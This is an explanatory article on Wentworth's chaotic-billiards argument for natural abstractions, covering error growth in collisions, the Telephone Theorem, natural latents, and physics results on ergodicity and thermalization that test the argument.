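# Wentworth's chaotic billiards: the argument that chaos produces natural abstractions

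## The billiard-table argument

On 18 March 2021, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), published the essay "Chaos Induces Abstractions" on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth claims that chaos makes almost everything about a physical system unpredictable in the long run, and that the few quantities that stay predictable make up a natural short description of the system. The argument starts with an idealised billiard table whose balls are perfect spheres, roll without friction and lose no energy when they collide.

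Chaos here means behaviour in which small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially with time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), James Clerk Maxwell argued in 1860 that two colliding spheres could show this sensitivity, but sustained study began only after Edward Lorenz found it in a small set of equations for fluid convection in 1963.

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a short summary of a system that keeps the information relevant far away from it in space, in time or along a chain of causes. The standard example is a gas, and it opens Wentworth's earlier essay *Public Static* (2020). A physicist can throw away the details of the individual particles, keep a few statistics such as their number and average energy, and still predict the pressure very precisely. LessWrong's *Abstraction* index lists more than two dozen posts by Wentworth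 on the theme before the billiards essay, the earliest from August 2019. The billiard-table argument gives one physical reason why such summaries should exist.

Less than three weeks later, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth set out the conjecture that the essay supports. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world allows short summaries of this kind, that human concepts are mostly such summaries, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. This overlap would make it easier to find human concepts inside an AI system.

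### How an aiming error grows

A shot is aimed straight down an evenly spaced row of balls, each of radius R, with neighbouring centres a distance L apart. The aim is off by a tiny angle Δθ, in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). For small angles, the sideways miss is about the distance travelled times the angle, so the moving ball's path passes about LΔθ from the centre of its target.

The balls touch when their centres are 2R apart. Without friction, they can push on each other only along the line joining their centres, so the struck ball moves off along that line. The sine of the angle between this line and the incoming path is LΔθ/2R, and for small angles the sine is nearly equal to the angle. Wentworth therefore estimates that each collision multiplies the error by roughly L/2R, the distance between collisions measured in ball diameters. *Billiards*, a page on the physics wiki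 PlasmaWiki, derives the same factor from the conservation of energy and momentum.

The figure needs a small correction. The incoming path already leans to one side of the row by Δθ, and the struck ball leaves towards the other side, so part of the deflection merely cancels the original error. Measured against the row, the new error is

Δθ₁ = −(L/2R − 1) Δθ

where the minus sign records the change of side. The next collision repeats the same geometry with Δθ₁ in place of Δθ. After n collisions the error therefore has the size (L/2R − 1)ⁿ Δθ.

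The missing 1 hardly matters when the balls are widely spaced, but when they are crowded it determines whether the error grows. The error grows only if L exceeds 4R, meaning that the gap between neighbours is wider than a ball. In a tighter row, each collision shrinks the error and straightens out a poor shot, so Wentworth's exponential growth does not occur. This exception matters less on an ordinary table, because most collisions there are off-centre, and Wentworth notes that errors then grow faster. A hit at 60 degrees from head-on roughly doubles the term L/2R.

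If L = 10R, the centres of standard pool balls are about 29 centimetres apart, and each collision multiplies the error by 10/2 − 1 = 4. An initial aiming error of a millionth of a radian, equivalent to missing by a millimetre at a distance of a kilometre, grows to about a thousandth of a radian after five collisions. For ten collisions the formula gives 4¹⁰ millionths, or about one radian, but the small-angle approximation fails just before that point. A ball travelling more than about 0.2 radians off the row misses its next neighbour, and the error exceeds that angle at the ninth collision.

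If each collision quadruples the error, a player who aims a thousand times more accurately can foresee only about five more collisions, since four to the fifth power is 1,024. Errors grow even faster on longer shots. PlasmaWiki gives the length of a table as about nine feet, or 48 ball diameters, and over such distances an error of a millionth of a radian grows to a full radian within four collisions.

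*You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, makes a similar calculation for a ball bouncing without friction between three fixed disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the next. The uncertainty in the ball's path grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough that the ball could either hit a disk dead centre or miss it. A better launcher would not solve this, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that this limit on prediction applies even to an arbitrarily capable intelligence.

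Growth of this kind is not enough for chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. The rule is unstable, since it drives neighbouring values apart, but it is not chaotic, because the values grow without limit. A chaotic system must also fold its spreading paths back into a limited region. On a billiard table, the cushions do this by keeping the balls in play, so errors grow only until they are as large as the table.

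An error in the total energy stays the same size as the balls collide. The energy of a moving ball is half its mass times the square of its speed, so an observer who overestimates the speed of the opening shot by 1% overestimates the energy by about 2%. Collisions pass this energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so the error is still about 2% after ten collisions or ten thousand. Physicists call such a total a conserved quantity. On a less than perfect table, stray air molecules might add or remove a little energy, but the collisions would not magnify that disturbance as they magnify an error in angle. The balls' total momentum is not conserved, because every bounce off a cushion reverses part of it.

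### Where the information goes

The player's knowledge of the starting angle can be counted in binary digits. Multiplying a binary number by 4 moves its digits two places to the left, just as multiplying a decimal number by 100 does. A player who knows the angle to within a millionth of a radian knows about 20 binary digits after the point. In the worked example, two more digits of the starting angle begin to visibly affect the balls' directions with each collision, so after ten collisions the player has no known digits left. Aiming a thousand times more accurately gives the player ten more digits, enough for five more collisions. The starting angle has infinitely many digits and any measurement gives only finitely many, so every player eventually runs out.

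Wentworth points to a puzzle in this. The table is deterministic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a given state always leading to the same later history. It is also reversible, so someone who knew the exact final positions and velocities could run the motion backwards and recover the opening shot. Two different openings can therefore never lead to the same final state. The information in the first measurement must still exist somewhere, yet the player who made that measurement can eventually forecast only the energy.

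Many states of the table fit the player's first measurement. A state is a full list of positions and velocities, four numbers for each ball, and physicists call the space of all such lists phase space. At the start, the candidate states form a small, compact blob in phase space. The balls' motion stretches the blob into a long thread and folds it repeatedly. Its volume never changes, because a system without friction preserves volume in phase space, so in that sense the player knows as much as before. But the thread eventually passes close to every state with the right energy. The player knows that the true state lies somewhere on the thread, and can infer almost nothing from this about whether a particular ball is on the left or the right of the table.

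At the start, the player has good information about the leading digits of each position and velocity, which describe what anyone can see, and none about the digits far back. The collisions mix the two. Afterwards, the player's information is about how the leading digits relate to the far-back ones, for example that the ball is on the left if the far-back digits have certain values. This doesn't help the player locate the ball without knowing the far-back digits.

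Wentworth illustrates the point with two coins. Someone flips both in secret and reports only that they match. Two of the four possible outcomes remain, both heads or both tails, so the report provides one bit of information about the pair. Each coin still has a one-half chance of showing heads, because all of the information is about the relation between the coins. A person who then sees one coin also knows the other, just as a player who somehow learned the far-back digits could again say where the balls are.

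A few unknown digits in the input can make a function's output almost unpredictable. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator*, a later essay that restates the argument, describes a function that takes a million binary digits and returns one, with a coin flip deciding the output for each possible input. An observer who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input digits is left with 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, about a quadrillion. With that many independent coin flips, almost exactly half of the outputs are 1, so the observer's best forecast differs from a probability of one half by only one or two parts in a hundred million. Long-range forecasts of billiard balls are similar, except for forecasts of conserved quantities.

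Wentworth argues that once the known digits have run out, an observer should predict the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out probability distribution compatible with what the observer still knows. A single ball on a suitable table is a simple case. The mathematics magazine Plus describes tables whose edges bulge inwards, on which the paths from a small range of starting positions and directions end up evenly distributed over the whole surface. Mathematicians call this property mixing, and how many real systems have it is open to argument.

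Knowing the energy narrows the distribution. If the observer knows the energy exactly, every state with that energy is equally likely. If the observer knows only the average energy, the most spread-out distribution with that average is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* connects this to the larger hypothesis by arguing that even a superintelligence measures with finite precision, so its best long-range forecast for a gas of such balls would be the same Boltzmann distribution that a human physicist uses.

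### From the table to a gas

Physicists have long used billiard balls as a model of gas molecules, and Wentworth uses the gas to relate the summary to something familiar. Like the energy, the number of balls and the size of the table stay the same through every collision, and the argument so far has treated them as fixed. If someone might add balls or move the walls, a forecaster needs to know these as well as the energy. The summary then consists of three numbers: the energy, the number of balls and the size of the container.

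These are the state variables of an ideal gas, the textbook model in which molecules take up no room and interact only by colliding. For a gas of single atoms, such as helium, two formulas relate them to temperature and pressure. The temperature T follows from the energy E and the number of atoms N through E = (3/2)NkT, and the pressure P then follows from the volume V through the gas law, PV = NkT. For example, if a 25-litre container holds one mole of helium, about 6 × 10²³ atoms, with a total energy of 3,740 joules, its temperature is about 300 kelvin, as in a warm room, and its pressure is close to atmospheric. A complete description of the same gas would take six numbers for each atom, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ in all.

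An observer can also replace the three numbers with others that carry the same information, such as pressure, temperature and volume. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides of a talk Wentworth gave in May 2021, again uses billiards as its first example and includes the gas law.

The other numbers become useless for prediction very quickly. Gizmodo's *The Physical Limit of Trick Shots in Billiards* reports a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that uncertainty about a single electron makes an entire system of molecules unpredictable after about 60 collisions. Wentworth thinks most dynamical systems are like the gas in that they conserve information about some quantities while chaos wipes out the rest. Wentworth later generalized this idea as the Telephone Theorem.

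Wentworth presents the essay as background meant to show why the ideas about abstraction are plausible. He describes the opening sections as a standard primer on chaos theory. He wrote the essay from memory, deliberately left out some technical details, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

Wentworth also acknowledges a gap in the reasoning. Some information survives, but the summary of it may not be short. A system with a mole of variables might reduce to a mole minus ten million, which would be useless as a summary. He observes that the summaries people find in practice are far smaller, though not always as small as the three numbers for a gas. He treats how small they are as an empirical question that cannot be settled with the billiard-table example.

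## From billiards to a general claim about useful concepts

Wentworth's larger claim is that the physics of a system, more than the mind studying it, determines which summary of the system is worth keeping. Nate Soares, who had worked towards a similar theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later criticised Wentworth's mathematics, has an example that shows how strong the claim is. In it, someone numbers the particles in a box of gas, measures them all to some finite precision, and tries to predict particle 57's velocity a long time later.

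A forecaster who knows little physics does badly, but improves by learning more until reaching the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the spread of velocities that follows from the average energy per particle. For helium at 300 kelvin, the forecast for the particle's velocity in any chosen direction is then a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 790 metres per second. Soares points out that a slightly cleverer forecaster finds no further quantity that narrows the curve. The next improvement requires knowing the starting state precisely enough, and computing enough, to simulate the whole history of collisions.

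In *The Plan* (2025), an annual research update, Wentworth calls this approach "territory-first". The territory is the physical system, as opposed to anyone's mental map of it. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all end up with the same three numbers for the gas. A "mind-first" approach would instead start from trained neural networks and look for what their representations have in common.

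The argument still depends partly on the observer. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Daniel Filan asked where uncertainty could come from in a deterministic world. Wentworth answered that two different states of the table never evolve into the same state, but they can look the same to an observer. Someone using an eye and a ruler can't distinguish a ball in one place from a ball a nanometre to the side. A better instrument could not remove the problem entirely, because an observer has far fewer atoms than the rest of the universe and cannot store a record of all of it.

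This is a weak assumption about minds, because it is hard to imagine a physical mind that violates it. The argument also needs to assume that the observer wants long-range forecasts. A player planning a shot two collisions ahead should track the balls' positions, and energy becomes the right summary only for forecasts well beyond that.

### Other kinds of distance

In the billiards example, "far away" means far away in time. Wentworth extends the idea to space with the example of two people talking. The air between them is chaotic, so the listener can learn nothing about the motions of individual molecules in the speaker's body. The larger vibrations still reach the listener, who hears them as words.

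In the AXRP interview, Wentworth defines distance by nested boundaries. Each boundary must be a Markov blanket, meaning that whatever lies inside affects the outside only through the boundary. Larger and larger spheres around a house would qualify, and so would the complete states of a sealed box at successive moments. Filan asked about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth accepted that the two directions would give different abstractions. The natural summary therefore depends partly on where the observer stands, though any two observers in the same beam would agree on it.

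Chaos is only one of several ways to lose information. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string into a much longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Encryption uses this to hide gigabytes of text with a key of a few hundred bits. Someone without the key could in principle try every possibility, so the information still exists, but no feasible computation recovers it. Wentworth makes this point assuming P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Known constructions of pseudorandom generators need the stronger assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

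Simply not knowing the state of the environment can have the same effect. If one of Wentworth's two matching coins is the system and the other is its environment, a distant person who is told only that the coins match learns nothing about the system.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalised the argument in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) to anything that passes information along in steps. The theorem is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the versions that successive players hear. Each player hears only the player before, so Mₙ₊₁ depends on the earlier messages only through Mₙ. The theorem is about the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ, the number of bits by which hearing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀.

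Suppose the message is a yes or a no, equally likely in advance, and each player mishears it 1% of the time. The first listener has about 0.92 bits of information about the original, the tenth has 0.56 and the hundredth has about 0.013. With a longer message, players may garble every word but still pass on the right number of words. The last player then knows only the length of the original.

The proof begins with the fact that processing Mₙ cannot create new information about M₀. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can therefore only fall or stay level as n grows. It cannot fall below zero, so if it starts finite it converges to a limit, and for large enough n each further step loses almost no information.

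Now take a step that loses exactly nothing. A listener who hears both Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ can forecast M₀ from Mₙ alone, since Mₙ₊₁ adds only noise. Because the step lost nothing, the listener can forecast M₀ just as well from Mₙ₊₁ alone. The two forecasts must therefore be the same,

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of messages that can occur together. Each side is computable from one message, and the two sides always have the same value. Wentworth calls such a quantity a deterministic constraint, and it holds all the information about M₀ that remains. For a sealed box of gas, the "messages" are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times, and Wentworth's constraints are the conserved energy, particle count and volume.

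A quantity can also persist even if it changes slightly at every step. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece. Suppose every cut adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings. Each has accumulated n errors, so its length is typically off by √n millimetres, and in the long run a single string is useless as a record of the original's length.

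The average of all the strings is much better. Round k introduces 2ᵏ new errors, which contribute only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average, so the total variance after n rounds is

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

which never exceeds σ². After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, each typically off by about 3.2 millimetres, while their average is off by about 1 millimetre. The eleventh round moves the average by only about 0.02 millimetres, and later rounds move it less. The average is thus a constraint that becomes deterministic in the limit. Wentworth suspected that every constraint of this kind works by averaging out independent errors, but did not know.

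Applied to the perfect billiard table, the theorem gives less than one might expect. Because the table is deterministic and reversible, no step loses any information about its exact state. The quantity that persists is the entire state, and the "summary" is as large as the system. (Exact real-valued positions also contain infinitely many bits, while the theorem requires a finite amount at the start.)

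The energy stands out only if something destroys the rest of the information, such as noise at each step or an observer's limited precision. Limited precision fits the theorem awkwardly because an old rounded measurement can add information to a new one, and then the measurements don't form a chain. Noise fits better, and Wentworth's version of the gas example includes quantum uncertainty that the collisions amplify. But realistic noise from outside the box also changes the energy slightly, and over infinitely many steps, information about a nearly conserved quantity can be lost too. The energy of a well-insulated gas is useful because information about it lasts far longer than information about the molecules' positions, even if neither lasts forever.

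In March 2023, Soares published a critique centred on the fact that, as far as he could establish, the theorem was informative only for infinitely many variables. He also built an infinite example in which the mutual information in the limit differed from the limit of the finite values, so one could not treat the infinite case as an idealisation of a large finite one. He objected that the world contains only finitely many windows, so the theorem could not explain why "window" is a good concept. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, but he doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

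Part of the theorem still holds for finite chains. The information lost in a step equals the average divergence between the forecasts of M₀ before and after that step, so a small loss means nearly equal forecasts. The losses cannot add up to more than the starting information. If a listener starts with 1,000 bits and the chain has a million steps, at least one step must lose no more than a thousandth of a bit. This guarantees a plateau somewhere, but it does not locate the plateau or identify what persists there. Soares wanted a theory that could do both for trees and windows.

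Leon Lang raised a different complaint in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*. Lang found the mathematics close to a tautology, because to predict M₀ one need only keep the probabilities that Mₙ gives for M₀, and information cannot keep being lost forever. The interesting claim would be that something simple and measurable, such as a pressure or an average, can replace those probabilities, and Lang saw no general method for finding it. Lang also noted that the theorem keeps a single target, M₀, fixed. A person's concept of a nearby object has to help predict many distant things at once. Wentworth's essay partly anticipates the complaint about method by arguing that it is far easier to search for quantities that agree between neighbouring layers than to compute long-range probabilities directly. That makes the search more practical but doesn't guarantee that it will find anything simple.

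### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell drops the infinite chain and centers on the natural latent, a variable that captures all of the information that the parts of a system share, and nothing else. In an isolated gas, for example, the parts can be its detailed states at two well-separated times. Once one knows the average energy, the earlier state doesn't help predict the later one, so the energy captures everything the two states share. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. One can also work out the average energy from either state alone, so it contains no information found in only one of them. They call this second condition redundancy. A weaker form of it requires only that one can still work out the variable when any one part is left out.

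Temperature can do the same across space. A cubic millimetre of helium at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ atoms, enough to determine the temperature to about five parts in a billion. Two such samples from different corners of a container therefore give practically the same temperature. A single atom would not be enough, since its energy typically differs from the average by about 80%.

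In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) present the gas as an intuitive example and assume, without proof, that chaos makes distant parts of the gas independent once the temperature is known. The perfect table is again an exception, because its exact earlier state determines its later state regardless of the energy.

Some systems have no natural latent. For example, if a coin with an unknown bias is flipped three times, the flips are independent given the bias, but one flip isn't enough to work out the bias. If 1,000 flips are divided into two halves, either half gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias becomes an approximate natural latent.

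The paper's main theorem concerns translation between two observers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must account for all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is computable from every such variable Bob could use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

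The exact case has a short proof. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can compute her natural latent from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's variable allows just one value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable, since knowing X₁ trivially accounts for its connection with X₂. Alice's variable must then be computable from X₁. He could equally use X₂, so it must be computable from X₂ too. Being computable from both is the redundancy condition.

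These results also hold approximately, with explicit error bounds that the Telephone Theorem lacks. In a worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

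The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and real minds may not meet these conditions. The theorem also does not establish whether a particular part of the world contains any natural latents.

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (November 2025), Wentworth separates this result from the gas argument. He asks why people treat a water bottle as a thing but not the left half of a water bottle. The theorem about Alice and Bob gives a reason based on translation, since an agent that wants others to understand its concepts should choose natural latents. The gas argument and the Telephone Theorem rest instead on the structure of the environment, which leaves only a few quantities useful for prediction. The third possible foundation is the structure of minds, since training or evolution might push different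 minds towards the same internal organisation. Wentworth would like all three approaches to arrive at the same concepts, which he treats as a goal for future work.

Even a complete list of natural latents would not be a scientific theory. Wentworth notes in his 2025 update that the method may identify which variables belong in a high-level law without giving the law itself. The method might pick out pressure, volume and temperature, but a physicist would still have to discover that PV = NkT.

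### Predictions that survive missing information

Wentworth's *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* looks for the useful quantities in another way, by asking which predictions survive when a few inputs are missing. If k of the million inputs to its coin-flip function are unknown, the share of 1s among the remaining possible outputs typically differs from one half by about 2^(−k/2)/2. On average, the known inputs then provide about

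2⁻ᵏ / (2 ln 2) bits

of information about the output. With 50 inputs unknown, this comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits, even though the observer knows the other 999,950. Each additional unknown input halves the figure.

A majority vote, by contrast, is usually predictable even when 50 of the million inputs are unknown. If the inputs are random votes, the 999,950 known ones typically give one side a lead of about 800. The 50 missing votes can overturn a lead of at most 50, so the known votes already settle the result in about 96% of cases. An observer who always predicts that the leading side will win is right about 99.8% of the time.

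Almost all functions of many inputs resemble the random one. Real observers always lack some inputs, so Wentworth proposes that useful concepts correspond to the rare functions that are insensitive to most of them. This rarity alone is weak evidence about physics, because the laws of motion are not a random draw from all possible functions. The argument about the gas still depends on chaos making its long-range behaviour similarly sensitive. Insensitivity is also not enough to make a concept useful. For example, a function that copies one input and ignores the rest is less sensitive than a majority vote, and a function that always returns 1 is completely insensitive. Wentworth leaves open how to measure sensitivity in a way that would sort the quantities of a real system.

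A reader's comment on the essay shows that a conserved quantity can be extremely sensitive to individual parts of a system. In the comment's example, a law of physics flips an even number of bits in a long random string at every step. The string's parity, meaning whether it has an odd or even number of 1s, never changes, and after many steps it is all an observer can still predict about the string. However, an observer who has seen all but one of the bits has no idea what the parity is. Someone who also knows the parity can deduce the last bit, so the bits are not independent given the parity. Parity therefore fails both conditions for a natural latent over the bits. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both, and leaving out one molecule hardly changes the estimate.

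## Whether chaos leaves only conserved quantities

Wentworth claims that an isolated dynamical system keeps its energy and that chaos eventually makes everything else about it unpredictable. The first claim follows directly from the laws of motion. The second is much harder to establish, and mathematicians have proved it for some systems and refuted it for others.

### Hard balls and regular orbits

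The relevant property is ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, from almost any starting state, it spends time in each region of the states with the same total energy in proportion to that region's volume in phase space. Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics* why an ergodic system can have no conserved quantity besides energy. If each ball kept its own energy forever, the long-run average of one ball's energy would depend on the starting state, but in an ergodic system that average is the same for almost every starting state with the same total energy.

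Ergodicity alone does not make prediction difficult. A point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step eventually covers the circle evenly, but two nearby points stay the same distance apart, so a small error never grows. The billiard argument also needs the mixing described earlier.

For hard balls, the mathematics supports Wentworth's argument. In 1963 Yakov Sinai conjectured that they are ergodic on a torus, a table where a ball that leaves at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. He proved this for two discs in 1970. *Unconditional Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic Hypothesis* (Simányi 2008) extended the result to any number of balls with any masses, and *Singularities and nonhyperbolic manifolds do not coincide* (Simányi 2012) gave a proof "without any assumed hypothesis or exceptional model". According to Simányi's *Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai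 Ergodic Hypothesis for Typical Hard Disk Systems*, an ergodic system of hard balls also has a strong form of mixing. However, a torus has no cushions, so these theorems do not strictly cover Wentworth's table, and they give no estimate of how long the mixing takes.

With only one ball on a rectangular table, the motion is not chaotic. Each bounce reverses the ball's motion along one side of the table and leaves its motion along the other side unchanged. The ball's speeds parallel to the two sides therefore stay constant, and it never travels in more than four directions. An aiming error of a millionth of a radian puts it off course by only a millimetre per kilometre travelled, however many cushions it hits. Adding a fixed round post in the middle of the table would make the motion chaotic.

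Some textbook systems of thermal physics also fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) points out that the ideal gas is not ergodic. In a literal ideal gas, the molecules take up no room, so they never hit one another and each keeps its own speed. Solids are not ergodic either, because their molecules vibrate about fixed positions and reach only a small part of the states with the same total energy.

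A slight disturbance does not always turn a regular system chaotic. The Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser theorem, which Andrey Kolmogorov put forward in 1954 and Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser later completed, states that if the system is smooth enough and the disturbance small enough, most of the regular orbits survive in a slightly distorted form. A system that starts on one of these orbits stays on it forever, so its long-range behaviour depends on much more than its energy. The theorem does not apply to hard balls, because their collisions are abrupt. Before the theorem, as Lucente and colleagues recount, physicists considered the matter essentially solved. Henri Poincaré had shown that a typical small disturbance destroys a regular system's extra conserved quantities, at least those that a well-behaved formula can express, and Enrico Fermi had generalised the result in 1923.

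Fermi met the same difficulty in a computer simulation with John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou. They modelled a line of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. With perfectly linear springs, the motion is a sum of independent vibrations called normal modes, each of which keeps its own energy. The group put all the energy into the slowest mode and expected the nonlinearity to spread it among the others, but this did not happen even in long runs. Later simulations suggest that such chains do reach equilibrium, but that the time they take grows without limit as the energy per particle approaches zero.

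### Thermal behaviour without chaos

These counterexamples would matter less if chaos were unnecessary in the first place. In 1949 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin argued that ordinary thermal behaviour comes mainly from the number of particles. The argument covers quantities that are sums of one contribution per particle, such as kinetic energy or pressure. It also tolerates a small share of exceptional starting states. For a system of N particles, Khinchin proved that

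P(relative error ≥ c₁N^(−1/4)) ≤ c₂N^(−1/4)

where the relative error is the gap between the quantity's long-run average and its equilibrium value, as a fraction of that value, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of roughly ordinary size. The details of the motion play no part in the proof.

For a mole of gas, N^(−1/4) is about one in a million, so visible departures from equilibrium values are small and rare. For the 16 balls in a game of pool, N^(−1/4) is one half, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Chaos may therefore matter a good deal for the billiard table but much less for the gas it is meant to represent.

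Recent simulations show that a process called dephasing can replace chaos. Lucente and colleagues describe a chain of 1,000 particles joined by linear springs, a system with no chaos. It starts far from equilibrium, with energy in only some of its normal modes. Yet over a long enough time, the velocities of a single particle, number 123 in the line, follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. The particle's velocity is a sum of many sine waves with different frequencies. As the waves drift out of step, the sum comes to look random, though each wave remains regular. Dephasing takes a time proportional to the length of the chain.

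*Thermalization in high-dimensional systems* (Baldovin, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a piston resting on a gas of 1,024 particles. In one, the particles repel each other and the motion is chaotic. In the other, they pass through each other and interact only by striking the piston, and the motion is not chaotic. Both pistons start ten standard deviations from their equilibrium positions, and their oscillations die away in much the same way.

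The Toda chain is a harder case because its springs are strongly nonlinear: they push back exponentially harder as they compress. The chain is still perfectly regular, with one conserved quantity for every particle. Lucente and colleagues started a 256-particle Toda chain with every spring relaxed and tracked a stretch of 16 particles. The stretch's average kinetic and potential energies both settled at the values standard theory predicts from a single temperature.

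One objection to such work is that we can learn little about a large system from a few particles or vibrations. Giachello, Vianello and Gradenigo (2026), in *Thermalization of coarse-grained variables in the Toda lattice*, answered it by tracking groups containing between 0.2% and 80% of the modes in a chain of 1,023 particles. They drew the starting states from the Boltzmann distribution and measured how long a group with more than its usual share of energy kept the excess. The excess always decayed as an exponential or a mixture of exponentials. For the largest groups of randomly mixed modes, it fell to 37% of its initial value in about 670 time units, roughly a third of the period of the chain's slowest small vibration.

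However, not every quantity reaches its equilibrium value. Baldovin and colleagues also calculated what happens when someone displaces a single particle in a linear chain and lets go. In their model, a further spring ties each particle to its own place. Nearly all the particles end up with the same average local energy, but this is not the equilibrium value. If the tethers are twice as stiff as the springs between neighbours, it is about 5% too low by their formulas. An ordinary, coarse measurement would therefore reveal something about the starting state, no matter how late it was made.

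Slightly nonlinear springs remove this kind of discrepancy, but very slowly. In a simulation with a comparable starting state, the local energies had still not reached equilibrium after about 520,000 time units, but had by 270 million. Baldovin and colleagues conclude that without chaos, reaching equilibrium depends on which quantity one measures, whereas with chaos every quantity gets there eventually. A smaller study, *Thermalization, Chaos and Hydrodynamics in Classical Hamiltonian Systems* (2023), had similar results. It found no sign of equilibrium in a linear chain of 32 particles, but a Toda chain of the same length reached it from a sufficiently varied set of starting states.

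These results help Wentworth in one respect: short summaries are more common than the billiard argument implies, since even a system without chaos can have them. But the results also show that a summary can be short because of which quantities were chosen. A complete long-range description of the Toda chain needs all 1,023 conserved quantities, half as many numbers as the chain's full state. This is close to the useless summary that Wentworth worried about. Gradenigo (2020), in *Statistical mechanics of an integrable system*, calls chaos irrelevant to reaching equilibrium in very large systems, provided the observer avoids quantities that depend strongly on one or a few of the conserved ones.

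### What matters before equilibrium

Even where chaos eventually erases everything but the conserved quantities, most useful predictions concern an earlier time. A molecule of room air collides several billion times a second, so its velocity quickly becomes useless for forecasting. A sound takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a five-metre room, and a draught can last for minutes. In perfectly still air, a difference in a vapour's concentration takes seconds to even out over a centimetre and about half a day over a metre. The energy, particle count and volume of the whole room are not enough to predict any of these things.

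Approximate conservation answers much of this objection. Collisions between molecules conserve mass, momentum and energy at the place where they occur, so the amount of each in a small block of air can change only by flowing through the block's sides. These amounts change more slowly in larger blocks. An observer can therefore track five numbers per block: the mass, the energy and the three components of momentum. Wind, sound and differences in temperature are patterns in these numbers, and the equations of fluid dynamics describe how the numbers change.

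The resulting summary is far longer than three numbers but far shorter than a full description. For a room of 50 cubic metres divided into one-centimetre cubes, the summary takes 250 million numbers, while the positions and velocities of the molecules would take about 7 × 10²⁷. The right block size depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict and in how much detail. Turbulent air is itself chaotic, so even these slower quantities gradually become unpredictable.

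Friction causes a different problem. If the cloth slows a rolling ball by a tenth of a metre per second every second, a ball moving at two metres per second stops after 20 seconds. Its energy goes into warming the cloth and the air, where it is no use for predicting the game. The position of each ball lasts, although the frictionless model discards that information. Chaos still prevents a player from forecasting those positions from a powerful opening shot. But once the balls stop, their positions are the best guide to the next shot, and they stay fixed even though no conservation law specifies them. Similarly, a solid object keeps its shape because its molecules lack the energy to rearrange themselves.

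### Information lost to whom

On Wentworth's frictionless table, information disappears only for someone who ignores fine detail. Physicists represent this by coarse-graining, which means treating many detailed states as one. A philosophical critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis, published in 2026, argues that coarse-graining undermines Wentworth's "territory-first" view. Entropy calculated from the exact probability distribution never changes, because the motion preserves volume in phase space. Entropy rises only after someone divides phase space into cells. The critique concludes that different observers could draw the cells differently and arrive at different summaries, since the microscopic laws do not determine the cells.

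The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this problem as unsolved. Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the arrangements of a gas works only if the cells line up with the axes of position and momentum, and it fails if they shrink to zero size. None of the proposed justifications is entirely satisfactory.

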